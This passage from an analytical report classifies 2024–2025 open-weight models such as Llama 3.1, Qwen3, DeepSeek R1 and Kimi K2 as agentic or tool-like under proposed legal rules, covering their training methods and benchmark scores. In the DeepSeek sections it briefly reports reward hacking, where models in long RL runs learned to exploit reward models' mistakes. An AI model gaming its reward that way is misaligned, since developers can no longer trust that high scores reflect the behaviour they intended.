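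L = −log σ(β log[π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)]).

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a message, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function σ is the same as in the formula for Llama 2's reward model. The constant β, which Meta set to 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the earlier model. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected message to the preferred one. Meta added a second term to keep the preferred message's probability from dropping.

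The model does not attempt any tasks during this stage. Meta ran six rounds of training, each applying DPO to existing pairs of messages. The loss depends on which message a person preferred at one point in a conversation, not on whether the task eventually succeeded. Llama 3.1 therefore fails the narrow form. Meta also tried proximal policy optimisation, the RL algorithm it had used for Llama 2-Chat, but found that DPO took less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

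Developers disagree on whether DPO is RL. Meta contrasts it with "more complex reinforcement learning algorithms", while Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) classifies it as "offline reinforcement learning". By Alibaba's usage, Llama 3.1 received RL on tool conversations and so meets the narrow form. A law that used the narrow form would have to define RL, because relying on developers' labels would put identical training into different classes.

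### One version, three sizes

The procedure in Meta's report applies to the 405-billion-parameter model unless the report states otherwise. Meta used that model to improve the two smaller ones, which may have received a somewhat different mixture of data. All three use the same tool-call format, and the interface rule classifies them the same way.

Meta recommends its 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models for applications that combine conversation with tools. It says the 8-billion-parameter model "can not reliably maintain a conversation alongside tool calling definitions", so developers can use it for a tool call but should remove the tool instructions for ordinary conversation. This is a serious limitation for an agent, which needs its tool definitions throughout a task and may have to talk to the user between calls.

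The scores in Meta's report show only part of this difference. They come from four function-calling tests, including the Berkeley leaderboard, that use tools the model has not seen.

| Model | Berkeley leaderboard | API-Bank | Nexus | API-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 82.6% | 38.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.8% | 90.0% | 56.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.5% | 92.3% | 58.7% | 35.3% |
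| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 55.8% | 24.7% | 4.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | not reported | 73.1% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 91.3% | 56.1% | 41.4% |

The smallest Llama 3.1 model scores within about 12 points of the largest on the Berkeley leaderboard and API-Bank. Those two results alone give little reason to expect Meta's warning. The gap is much wider on API-Bench, where the smallest model scores 8.2% and the largest 35.3%. The table in Meta's report lists one rival as "Mistral 7B" without a version number, so it is unclear whether Meta tested a release with function calling.

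### Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Its technical report lists "easier tool use" among the improvements over Qwen2 and mentions two new tokens for tools in the vocabulary that all Qwen2.5 models share. The chat template that Alibaba published with the weights uses the Hermes format, named after a series of fine-tuned models by Nous Research. The system message lists the functions, and the model writes each call as a JSON object between an opening and a closing tag.

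The report does not explain how Alibaba taught the models to do this. It lists nine areas of work on the supervised data, including long texts, mathematics, coding and understanding tables, but not tool use. The "agents" it mentions under coding are programs that generated exercises in different programming languages. Alibaba also ran unit tests on code in a sandbox to check the training examples. Neither detail shows that Qwen2.5 learned to act on tool results.

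Alibaba used RL to improve Qwen2.5's individual answers. In the offline stage, it built about 150,000 pairs of good and bad responses on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and trained the model on them with DPO. In the online stage, the model wrote eight responses to each query, and a reward model scored them for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. Each sample was one query and one response. The comparison of the 72-billion-parameter chat model with its rivals covers general knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but not tool use.

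Qwen2.5 therefore counts as agentic under the interface rule, though its training on the format is inferred from the template, the new tokens and the claim of easier tool use. Under the training rule, its entry is "no agent training disclosed", although its more than one million supervised examples could easily have included some multi-step tool use. Other groups later trained agents from Qwen2.5, but that does not change the classification of the original release.

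Llama 3.3 is a single model that replaced the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its licence, in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), gives the release date as December 6, 2024. Meta's *Llama 3.3* describes the same three built-in tools and a more flexible format for other functions. When asked about the weather in San Francisco and Seattle, the model can request both reports at once.

Meta published much less about how it trained Llama 3.3 than about Llama 3.1. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3*, Meta disclosed nothing about the fine-tuning data beyond an assurance of its quality. Llama 3.3 supports the same tools as Llama 3.1, so it probably inherited that model's tool training, but a strict reading of the training rule gives it the weaker entry. It would then look less agentic than its predecessor only because Meta disclosed less.

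### Multi-step results

Llama 3.1 and both Mistral releases came out before SWE-bench Verified, so their original documents have no score on it. The function-calling tests in Meta's report can't substitute for that benchmark, because they mostly measure whether a model can write the right call. In its model card for Llama 3.3, Meta used the second version of the Berkeley leaderboard, which SemiAnalysis describes as checking the syntax of the calls a model generates.

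The closest Meta came to testing longer work was a human evaluation of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Meta collected 2,000 requests that involved running code, drawing plots or reading uploaded files, and compared the model with GPT-4o running in OpenAI's system for building assistants. Raters clearly preferred Llama 3.1 on code and plots but preferred GPT-4o on uploaded files. The evaluation measured only these preferences, not how often either system completed the task.

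Llama 3.3 did very poorly on a later benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (April 2026), which groups tasks into sessions of four. Llama 3.3 70B completed 14.06% of the tasks and none of the sessions. GPT-4o, also from 2024, completed 54.88% of the tasks and 11.72% of the sessions. Even the best model listed, a version of Gemini 2.0, completed only 14.45% of the sessions.

The breakdown by task type makes the Llama score hard to accept as a measure of skill, and weak evidence that Llama 3.3 could not work as an agent. Llama 3.3 scored 52.73% on tasks that called for plain conversation, 3.52% on tasks that needed a single tool and zero on tasks that needed several. Its predecessor had scored 84.8% on the Berkeley leaderboard, so a near-total failure at single calls suggests a mismatch between the test's format and the one Meta trained the model to use. The results also list 1-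 and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 models, sizes that Meta published only under the name Llama 3.2, and both outscore the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Assistants with an agent's interface

Under the interface rule, many models counted as agentic by the end of 2024, although their makers had presented them mainly as assistants. Meta's model card headed *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* gives "assistant-like chat" as the purpose of the instruction-tuned models. Meta's technical report describes tools as a way to turn "pure chat models into more general assistants".

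Part of the case for calling these models agentic anyway comes from Meta's own publicity. *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) promises that developers can build "custom agents and new types of agentic behaviors", and adds that Meta always intended Llama models to be part of a larger system that can call external tools. Training a model on a set format for tool calls should also reduce the formatting errors that ended many attempts in AgentBench. Once a model can write reliable calls, software can execute them with no human in between, which is one of the characteristics that Chan and colleagues associate with greater agency. Someone who wants to restrict agents before they do harm has reason to count a tool-calling interface as agentic, since only a short loop of code is then needed to make the model an agent.

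One argument against the rule is that Brave Search and Wolfram Alpha only look things up or calculate, and the user then reads the answer and decides what to do. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, also consults data on a user's behalf. Function calling can be used just to get a single machine-readable output from a model, with no second step. Another objection is that the rule ignores competence. It puts the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in the same class as Llama 3.1 405B and does not account for Meta's warning about the 8-billion-parameter model.

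The objections are stronger for some of these releases than for others. Meta trained Llama 3.1 to choose a call, read the result and choose again, so it can fairly be classed as agentic even though Meta called it an assistant. The case for this rests mainly on the training, since the interface adds little evidence. The documents for Mistral 7B v0.3 contain only a set of markers and a statement that it supports function calling, which is too little to show that Mistral AI made it to carry out multi-step tasks.

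## December 2024 to May 2025: DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba made RL central to their training in this period, but most of it did not involve tools. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by RL on mathematics, programming and logic problems. Despite this RL, R1 fits the tool-like class better than Llama 3.1, which had agent training but, by Meta's definition, no RL. Alibaba's Qwen3 did receive RL on multi-step tool use, but only in its two largest versions. The six smaller versions were distilled from those two, so the rules must specify whether a distilled model belongs in its teacher's class.

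| Release | Date | Parameters | Tool-call format | Agent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on any one token | Yes, by inference | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | As V3 | No | Almost certainly none |
| R1 distillations | January 2025 | 1.5 to 70 billion | No | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | March 2025 | As V3 | Yes | None disclosed |
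| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion, of which 22 billion work on any one token | Yes | RL |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 32 billion | Yes | RL |
| Six smaller Qwen3 models | April 2025 | 0.6 to 30 billion | Yes | Unclear: distilled from the two largest |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | As V3 | Yes | None disclosed |

### DeepSeek V3 and its March 2025 update

After pretraining V3, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 1.5 million supervised examples and then applied RL. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the examples for mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles came indirectly from an internal version of R1. R1's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so for each subject DeepSeek trained an expert model on both ordinary answers and R1's answers, and used RL to combine R1's accuracy with the brevity of the ordinary answers. It then sampled many answers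 from the experts, kept the best and fine-tuned V3 on those. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older DeepSeek model wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

The RL stage rewarded complete answers. If a rule could check an answer, a program scored it, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running a contest program on test cases. A reward model scored all other answers. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. DeepSeek describes no task in which V3 called a tool and continued from the result, so under the training rule V3 is listed as "no agent training disclosed".

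DeepSeek does not mention tool calls in its account of V3's post-training either. The evidence that V3 supported them is in the model card for V3-0324, the March 2025 update, where DeepSeek lists more accurate function calling, "fixing issues from previous V3 versions". The original V3 must therefore have had function calling, with faults, so by inference it is agentic under the interface rule.

Within hours of V3-0324's release, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324* that it consisted of 641 gigabytes of files, an empty README and a more permissive licence than V3's. There was therefore no documentation that day to which the interface rule could be applied. The model card that DeepSeek later supplied reports large gains on tests that involve no tools. V3-0324 scored 59.4% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from V3's 39.6%, and 49.2%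 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, up from 39.2%.

V3-0324 belongs to the same classes as V3, but the evidence under the interface rule is firmer. GitHub (2025) announced on April 8 that V3-0324 was available on its hosting service and that it would retire the original V3 there three days later. The retirement did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

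DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL alone, without any supervised examples of reasoning. R1-Zero received a question and a template that asked for its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A program then calculated the reward:

r = r(accuracy) + r(format).

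For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For a contest problem, it depended on whether the code passed a set of test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model had used the tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because it had found that, in long RL runs, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking).

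To turn rewards into updates, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Proximal policy optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO does without that network. The model answers the same question *G* times, and each answer *i* gets an advantage that compares its reward with those of the whole group:

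A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training then adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) Σ_i [min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i],

averaged over questions. Here ρ_i is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer *i*, divided by the probability that the version which wrote the answer had assigned to it. The clip function limits ρ_i to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which stops a single batch from changing the model too much. D_i measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

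DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 16 answers to each question. If all 16 use the tags correctly but only four are right, the right answers each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the right ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones. If all 16 are instead right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, as it increasingly checked and revised its work.

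R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It made them by taking correct answers from R1-Zero and having human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style.
2. **Reasoning RL.** DeepSeek applied GRPO with rule-checked rewards, as for R1-Zero, and added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
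3. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model from the previous stage wrote several answers to each of many reasoning prompts, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 other examples, covering writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. Some of these came from V3's supervised data.
4. **General RL.** DeepSeek continued with GRPO for 1,700 steps on a wider range of prompts.

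In the last stage, the reward for a batch of answers was

r = r(reasoning) + r(general) + r(language).

DeepSeek still used rules to check the answers to reasoning problems. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored the answers to general requests. DeepSeek included these requests only in the final 400 steps, because longer training against reward models led to reward hacking.

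### Why R1's training is not agent training

At every stage of R1's RL, the model received a question and wrote one complete answer. A compiler might then run the code in that answer, but the model received only a numerical reward after it had finished. It never saw the compiler's output, so it could not use the result to choose its next action the way a model in agent training does.

Fixing bugs was the one kind of task in the RL data that resembled an agent's work. DeepSeek collected 8,000 bugs from real projects on GitHub, along with 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 contest problems. For each bug, the model received a description of the issue and the faulty code, and had to produce a version that passed the tests. SWE-bench Verified draws on the same kind of material. As Guo and colleagues describe the task, however, the model only wrote a code solution and did not search through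 files or run tests.

The supervised data also suggest that R1 was not trained to use tools. DeepSeek reports 804,745 examples averaging 1.0 rounds of conversation each, and warns that this may limit R1 in longer exchanges. Some of these examples could be whole tool trajectories counted as one round, but DeepSeek's list of R1's limitations makes that unlikely. DeepSeek writes that R1 "cannot leverage tools, such as search engines and calculators" to improve its answers, and that it is worse than existing models at producing structured output. DeepSeek adds that an RL environment for tool use would not be hard to build and that it expects the next version to solve the problem, which implies that it had not built such an environment for R1.

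According to the same list, R1 improved little on V3 in software engineering because DeepSeek had not applied large-scale RL extensively to such tasks. Checking a repair to a large project takes a long time, and waiting for the result slows down RL.

R1 is therefore tool-like under the narrow form of the training rule, about as certainly as a developer's paper can show. It is probably tool-like under the broad form too, but there is a small doubt because DeepSeek reused part of V3's supervised data and has not published it. R1 is also tool-like under the interface rule, since DeepSeek says the model cannot use tools, which makes it very unlikely that R1 was trained on a tool-call format.

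A law that classified every model trained with RL as an agent would misclassify R1, as it would Llama 2-Chat. A law that named GRPO would also misclassify R1, because the GRPO formula is not specific to single answers. The same update trains an agent if each answer is replaced by a trajectory and the reward depends on whether the task succeeded, so only the tasks distinguish the two kinds of training.

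DeepSeek's RL on hard problems made R1 much better than V3 at the kind of problem it was trained on, but no better at calling functions. Alibaba compared the two models on version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard for its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), and R1 scored 56.9% against V3's 57.6%. On the contest site Codeforces, R1's rating was 2,029 against V3's 1,134. These results count against the idea that reasoning RL also improves skill with tools. Neither test measures drive, however, so RL on hard problems could still make a model more agent-like whatever the tasks are. That would fit the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares's online companion that training for effectiveness tends to produce drive. Some of R1's habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach, would certainly be useful to an agent.

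R1's score also shows that it can write tool calls, so "cannot leverage tools" is too strong if it means otherwise. Alibaba tested rival models both with their own function-calling format and with the functions described in an ordinary prompt, and used the better result. R1 got more than half of the test right with one of these methods. Like Llama 2-Chat, it made tool calls without having learned a format for them.

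### Software scores from a fixed pipeline

DeepSeek published results on SWE-bench Verified for all three of its main models. V3 solved 42.0% of the problems, R1 solved 49.2% and R1-0528 solved 57.6%. None of these scores count under the performance rule, because DeepSeek obtained them with Agentless, a program that doesn't let the model choose its actions. If they did count, R1-0528 would pass and R1 would miss by less than a percentage point.

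Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Agentless* whether software repair needed autonomous agents. Their program takes every issue through the same three phases.

1. **Localisation.** The program shows the model the issue and a tree of the project's files, and asks which files look suspicious. A separate search adds more. The program then shows the model an outline of the functions in those files and asks it to narrow the search to particular places in the code.
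2. **Repair.** The program shows the model the code at those places and asks for several candidate fixes.
3. **Validation.** The model writes tests that should reproduce the fault. The program runs them together with the project's existing tests, ranks the candidates and submits the best.

The process has multiple steps only in the loose sense that the program queries the model many times. The order is fixed in advance, and the model cannot decide to open another file or rerun a test. The performance rule is meant to detect skill at choosing actions in response to results, but Agentless's code determines those actions. People use terms such as "agent" loosely here. For example, *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) lists Agentless among software agents but also says it has "no autonomy".

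An agentic scaffold would not necessarily score higher than a fixed pipeline. Agentless, which is a fixed pipeline, solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per problem, more than any open-source agent of the time. Xia and colleagues argue that when the models of 2024 were free to choose their own actions, they were easily confused, took 30 or 40 turns and built on their own early mistakes. R1 may have had the same weakness, in which case it would score lower as an agent than the 49.2% it scored with a fixed pipeline.

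R1-0528 shows how much could depend on this. The results site Codesota's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* page lists it at 44.6%, which is 13 points below DeepSeek's figure and on the other side of the 50% line. The entry names no scaffold, so it can't settle the matter either. The performance rule gives no verdict on V3, R1 or R1-0528 from these figures. (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 report of July 2025 later compared V3-0324 with Qwen3 on software tasks.)

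The Agentless scores are still useful for comparing models. In DeepSeek's tests of December 2024, Llama 3.1 405B solved 24.5% of the problems and Qwen2.5 72B solved 23.8%, compared with 50.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 closed most of the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed one on this pipeline, without any disclosed agent training.

### R1-0528 adds function calling

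DeepSeek updated R1 on May 28, 2025. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1 0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that the new version added support for function calling. In its model card, DeepSeek describes the change as "enhanced support for function calling", which suggests that the earlier version already had some. VentureBeat's wording is the better description based on the R1 paper, though both could be defended given R1's score on the Berkeley leaderboard.

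The interface rule therefore separates R1 from R1-0528, although the two models are the same size. It also separates Mistral 7B v0.3 from the earlier versions. The results table in DeepSeek's model card, which NVIDIA also publishes, lists tool-use scores only for R1-0528. The model scored 37.0% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard. On τ-bench, it completed 63.9% of the retail tasks and 53.5% of the airline tasks.

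The τ-bench scores are better evidence of agency than the function-calling label, because a release that completes more than half of such multi-step tasks does more than answer questions. However, DeepSeek has not disclosed how it trained R1-0528 to do this, and the performance rule covers only software repair. R1-0528 is agentic under one rule and undetermined under the other two.

### Qwen3's four stages

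Alibaba published eight Qwen3 chat models in April 2025. Each has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, as R1 does, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers at once. The user chooses the mode with a setting or a short command in the prompt. Alibaba trained the largest models in four stages after pretraining, and the first three resemble parts of R1's training.

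1. **Cold start.** Alibaba fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. An earlier Alibaba reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions.
2. **Reasoning RL.** Alibaba applied GRPO to 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In 170 steps, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
3. **Thinking mode fusion.** A second round of supervised fine-tuning combined answers with and without written reasoning, so that a single model learned both modes.
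4. **General RL.** Alibaba trained the model on more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring. They included following instructions, keeping to a format, writing helpful answers and using tools.

Qwen3 differs from R1 in the tool-use part of its final stage. Alibaba trained the model to call tools through set interfaces. During RL, the model could go through "complete multi-turn interaction cycles with real environment execution feedback", which was meant to improve long sequences of decisions. The model therefore acted, received the actual result and acted again before the reward arrived. This is agent training by RL, and it meets even the narrow form of the training rule. Judging by their developers' documents, none of the 2023 or 2024 releases described above does.

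Alibaba does not say which tools or environments it used, how many tasks there were or how long they lasted. The table gives some idea of the effect. It shows the scores Alibaba reports for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode after each stage, on the Berkeley leaderboard, Alibaba's own ToolUse test and AIME 2024.

| Qwen3-32B after | Berkeley leaderboard | ToolUse | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | 69.0% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
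| Thinking mode fusion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 81.9% |
| General RL | 70.3% | 85.5% | 81.4% |

The ToolUse score rose by 15 points in the last stage, and the Berkeley score by only two. ToolUse covers single calls, multi-turn conversations and multi-step tasks, and checks whether the model recognises what the user wants and gets the format and arguments right. Alibaba has not published the test, and a developer's private test may resemble its training tasks, so the 15-point rise probably overstates the general improvement.

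Qwen3-32B already scored 69.0% on the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard after reasoning RL, before any tool training that Alibaba describes. It must have learned to call functions earlier, perhaps from code and synthetic instructions in the pretraining data. A model with no agent training could evidently have reached nearly the same score, so the leaderboard is a poor test of whether a release has had any.

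Alibaba seems to have regarded agent training as one item among many. It describes RL for agents that learn from their environment as a near-future priority and planned to devote more computing power to it. Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B are still agentic under both forms of the training rule, because the rule depends only on whether agent training took place. They are also agentic under the interface rule. The Qwen3 report contains no SWE-bench scores for them, so they can't be classified under the performance rule.

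### Six students and two teachers

Only those two models went through all four stages. Alibaba trained the other six, which have between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters, by distillation in two phases. In the off-policy phase, the smaller model, or student, imitated answers that larger models had written in both modes. In the on-policy phase, the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, the teachers. The measure of the gap was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* over the possible next tokens *v*, this is

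D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)],

which is zero only when the two models agree completely.

The on-policy phase is a little like RL because the student learns from its own attempts, but it uses no reward. The training signal is how the teacher would have continued at each point, and it doesn't include whether the student's answer was right.

Alibaba chose distillation because it took less computing time and worked better. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after the off-policy phase. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The experiment used only mathematics and code questions, so it does not show that distillation is also the better way to train an agent. But because distillation took about a tenth of the GPU time, other developers have good reason to make small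 models the same way, and the problem of classifying student models will come up again.

DeepSeek had also distilled R1 into smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. These models did well at mathematics but were poor at calling functions. In Alibaba's tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 21.5% on the Berkeley leaderboard, compared with 49.6% for Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 14.0%, compared with 47.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of that size. The comparison is rough because the models in each pair differ in more than their teacher, but it suggests that a distilled model learns the skills in its training examples and may lose, or never acquire, others. The R1 distillations are tool-like under the interface rule, and no document describes agent training for them.

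### Qwen3-8B under the three rules

Qwen3-8B is one of the six students, and small enough to run on a good home computer.

**The interface rule.** Alibaba tested every Qwen3 model on the Berkeley leaderboard in the models' native function-calling format. Qwen3-8B scored 68.1%, against 55.8% for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With a score this high, Qwen3-8B very likely had some training on that format, so it is agentic under this rule. Alibaba does not say whether the model learned the format from its teachers' outputs, from pretraining or from both.

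The broad form of the training rule counts training on a teacher's trajectories, so the distilled Qwen3 models meet it if Alibaba's distillation prompts included multi-step tool tasks. Alibaba says the off-policy phase gave these models basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes, but does not mention tools. Their entry is therefore "no agent training disclosed".

Alibaba presents distillation as a replacement for the four-stage process, and neither phase of distillation uses RL. Qwen3-8B therefore had no agent training by RL, which makes it tool-like under the narrow form of the training rule.

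**The performance rule.** Alibaba published no SWE-bench score for Qwen3-8B. Without a result from a multi-step scaffold, there is no verdict.

The thinking switch does not affect the first two rules, because both modes use the same weights, but it would matter to the third. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's score on the Berkeley leaderboard falls from 68.1% to 60.2%, and a similar drop on SWE-bench could move a release below the 50% line. Anyone who downloads the weights can turn thinking on, so the better mode should count. In July 2025, Alibaba began to publish thinking and non-thinking versions as separate sets of weights, marked 2507. Each set is a separate release and needs its own verdicts, which can't be based on the report on the April models.

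The results change if a student automatically takes its teacher's class.

| Rule | Judged on its own training | Given its teachers' class |
|---|---|---|
| Interface rule | Agentic | Agentic |
| Training rule, broad form | No agent training disclosed | Agentic |
| Training rule, narrow form | Tool-like | Agentic |
| Performance rule | No verdict | No verdict |

Inheritance completely changes the classification under the training rule, but it can't apply under the performance rule, because a test score describes only the release that was tested.

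One argument for inheritance is that on-policy distillation pulls the student's probabilities towards those of a model that has had agent training, so some of the effects may carry over even if the student is never trained with tools. Another is that it would close a loophole in the narrow form, which would otherwise let a developer train one large agent by RL, distil it into a dozen small models and publish those as tool-like.

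Qwen3-8B's test results do not show whether it gained anything from its teacher's agent training. It scored 68.1% on the Berkeley leaderboard, close to Qwen3-32B's 70.3%. However, Qwen3-32B had already scored 69.0% before its agent training, so Qwen3-8B could have reached its score by learning from a teacher that was not yet an agent. Scores on ToolUse, where agent training made a clear difference, would be more informative, but Alibaba reports them only for Qwen3-32B.

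Classifying a model by its teacher's class is also hard in practice because models can help train each other. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to produce V3's reasoning examples, then used V3 and its data to train the published R1. Under this rule, neither model could be classified before the other. A student trained only on an agentic teacher's algebra solutions would also count as agentic, even though it had never been trained on a tool call.

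The broad form classifies a student model by the data it learned from, which makes more sense than classifying it by its teacher. This closes most of the loophole, because a developer who wants to pass on an agent's skills would normally have to include multi-step tool trajectories. It also requires developers to disclose what their distillation prompts contained. Qwen3-8B remains borderline under the broad form until Alibaba does so.

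A list would also have to distinguish between two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. DeepSeek distilled R1-0528 into DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which according to SemiAnalysis has the same architecture as Qwen3-8B but uses R1-0528's tokenizer settings. Agent training has been disclosed for Qwen3-8B's teachers but not for R1-0528. If distilled models inherited their teachers' class, the training rule would classify the two models differently, even though nobody outside the two companies knows whether either model was trained on tool results.

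## July and August 2025: Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss

Three developers released open-weight models in July and August 2025 that they described as made for agents. Two were Chinese companies: Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July, and Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-4.5 at the end of that month. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5. All three developers disclosed agent training, and the main model from each solved more than half of SWE-bench Verified. These are the clearest agentic cases up to that point. The test results published with them also show that the working rules agree poorly about the models of the preceding months.

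| Release | Parameters | Working on any one token | Tool-call format | Agent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | Yes | Supervised fine-tuning and RL |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | Yes | Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories from RL-trained experts |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 12 billion | Yes | Not described separately |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Yes | RL |
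| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | Yes | RL |

### Kimi K2's synthetic tools and users

Moonshot announced K2 on the website of its chat assistant, Kimi, with the slogan that the model "does not just answer; it acts". Karnofsky had distinguished tools from agents in almost the same way in 2012. In one of Moonshot's examples, K2 plans a trip to a Coldplay concert in London using 17 tool calls for search, a calendar, email, flights, Airbnb and restaurant bookings.

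Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), explains why the company used simulation to produce most of its agent data. Ordinary text contains few examples of multi-step tool use, and real environments are expensive to build in large numbers and can raise privacy problems.

1. **Tools.** Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all of them built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. It then generated over 20,000 synthetic tools. It started from broad categories such as financial trading and robot control, divided them into narrower applications, and created tools for each one.
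2. **Agents.** It wrote system prompts for thousands of "agents" and gave each a different combination of tools. An agent in this sense is only a prompt and a set of tools, not a separate model.
3. **Tasks.** For each agent, it generated tasks ranging from simple to complex. Every task came with a rubric that listed the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use and some checkpoints along the way.
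4. **Trajectories.** A language model played the user, with a made-up personality and style of speaking. A simulator played the tools. It kept track of the effects of each call, so that an early action could change a later result, and it deliberately returned some partial failures.
5. **Filtering.** Another language model judged each trajectory against its rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that succeeded.

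Meta had also used copies of its own model to simulate users and services when it trained Llama 3.1. Moonshot's pipeline differs mainly in its scale and in checking whether the whole task succeeded. It produced tens of thousands of training examples, which Moonshot used for supervised fine-tuning.

A simulator can return results that no real tool would. This matters most for coding, so Moonshot added sandboxes, isolated environments that ran the code and reported which tests passed. Bai and colleagues credit the data with significant improvements in tool use, but they give no before-and-after scores, so it is unclear how much of K2's skill came from this stage. Having gone through this stage is still enough to put K2 in the agentic class under the broad form of the training rule.

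### Reinforcement learning with running code

Moonshot then trained K2 with RL on a mixture of tasks. For software engineering, it turned GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) into problems with executable tests. Its system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

DeepSeek had used similar material for R1, but R1 wrote one complete answer and received a score. Moonshot's training system supported long tasks in which K2 had to wait for a virtual machine or a code interpreter to respond before continuing. Moonshot paused the longest attempts and resumed them in the next round of training so that they would not hold up the others.

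For each problem *x*, the previous version of the model made *K* attempts, y₁ to y_K, and each attempt received a reward *r*. Training then minimised

L = (1/K) Σ_i [r(x, y_i) − r̄(x) − β log(π(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x))]²,

averaged over problems. Here r̄(x) is the mean reward of the *K* attempts, π and π_old are the probabilities that the new and previous versions assign to an attempt, and β is a positive constant that restrains the size of the change. As in GRPO, attempts that beat the group's average become more probable and those below it less so.

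Moonshot used the same formula for mathematics, logic puzzles, instruction following and creative writing. For creative writing, K2 produced the reward by comparing pairs of its own answers. This counts as agent training because it included multi-step tasks with feedback, which also put K2 in the agentic class under the narrow form.

Moonshot also trained a separate model to detect factual claims that the conversation didn't support, and used its judgements as a reward. Bai and colleagues consider this faithfulness essential for an agent. An invented tool result does more harm in the middle of a task than in a single answer, because later actions may depend on it.

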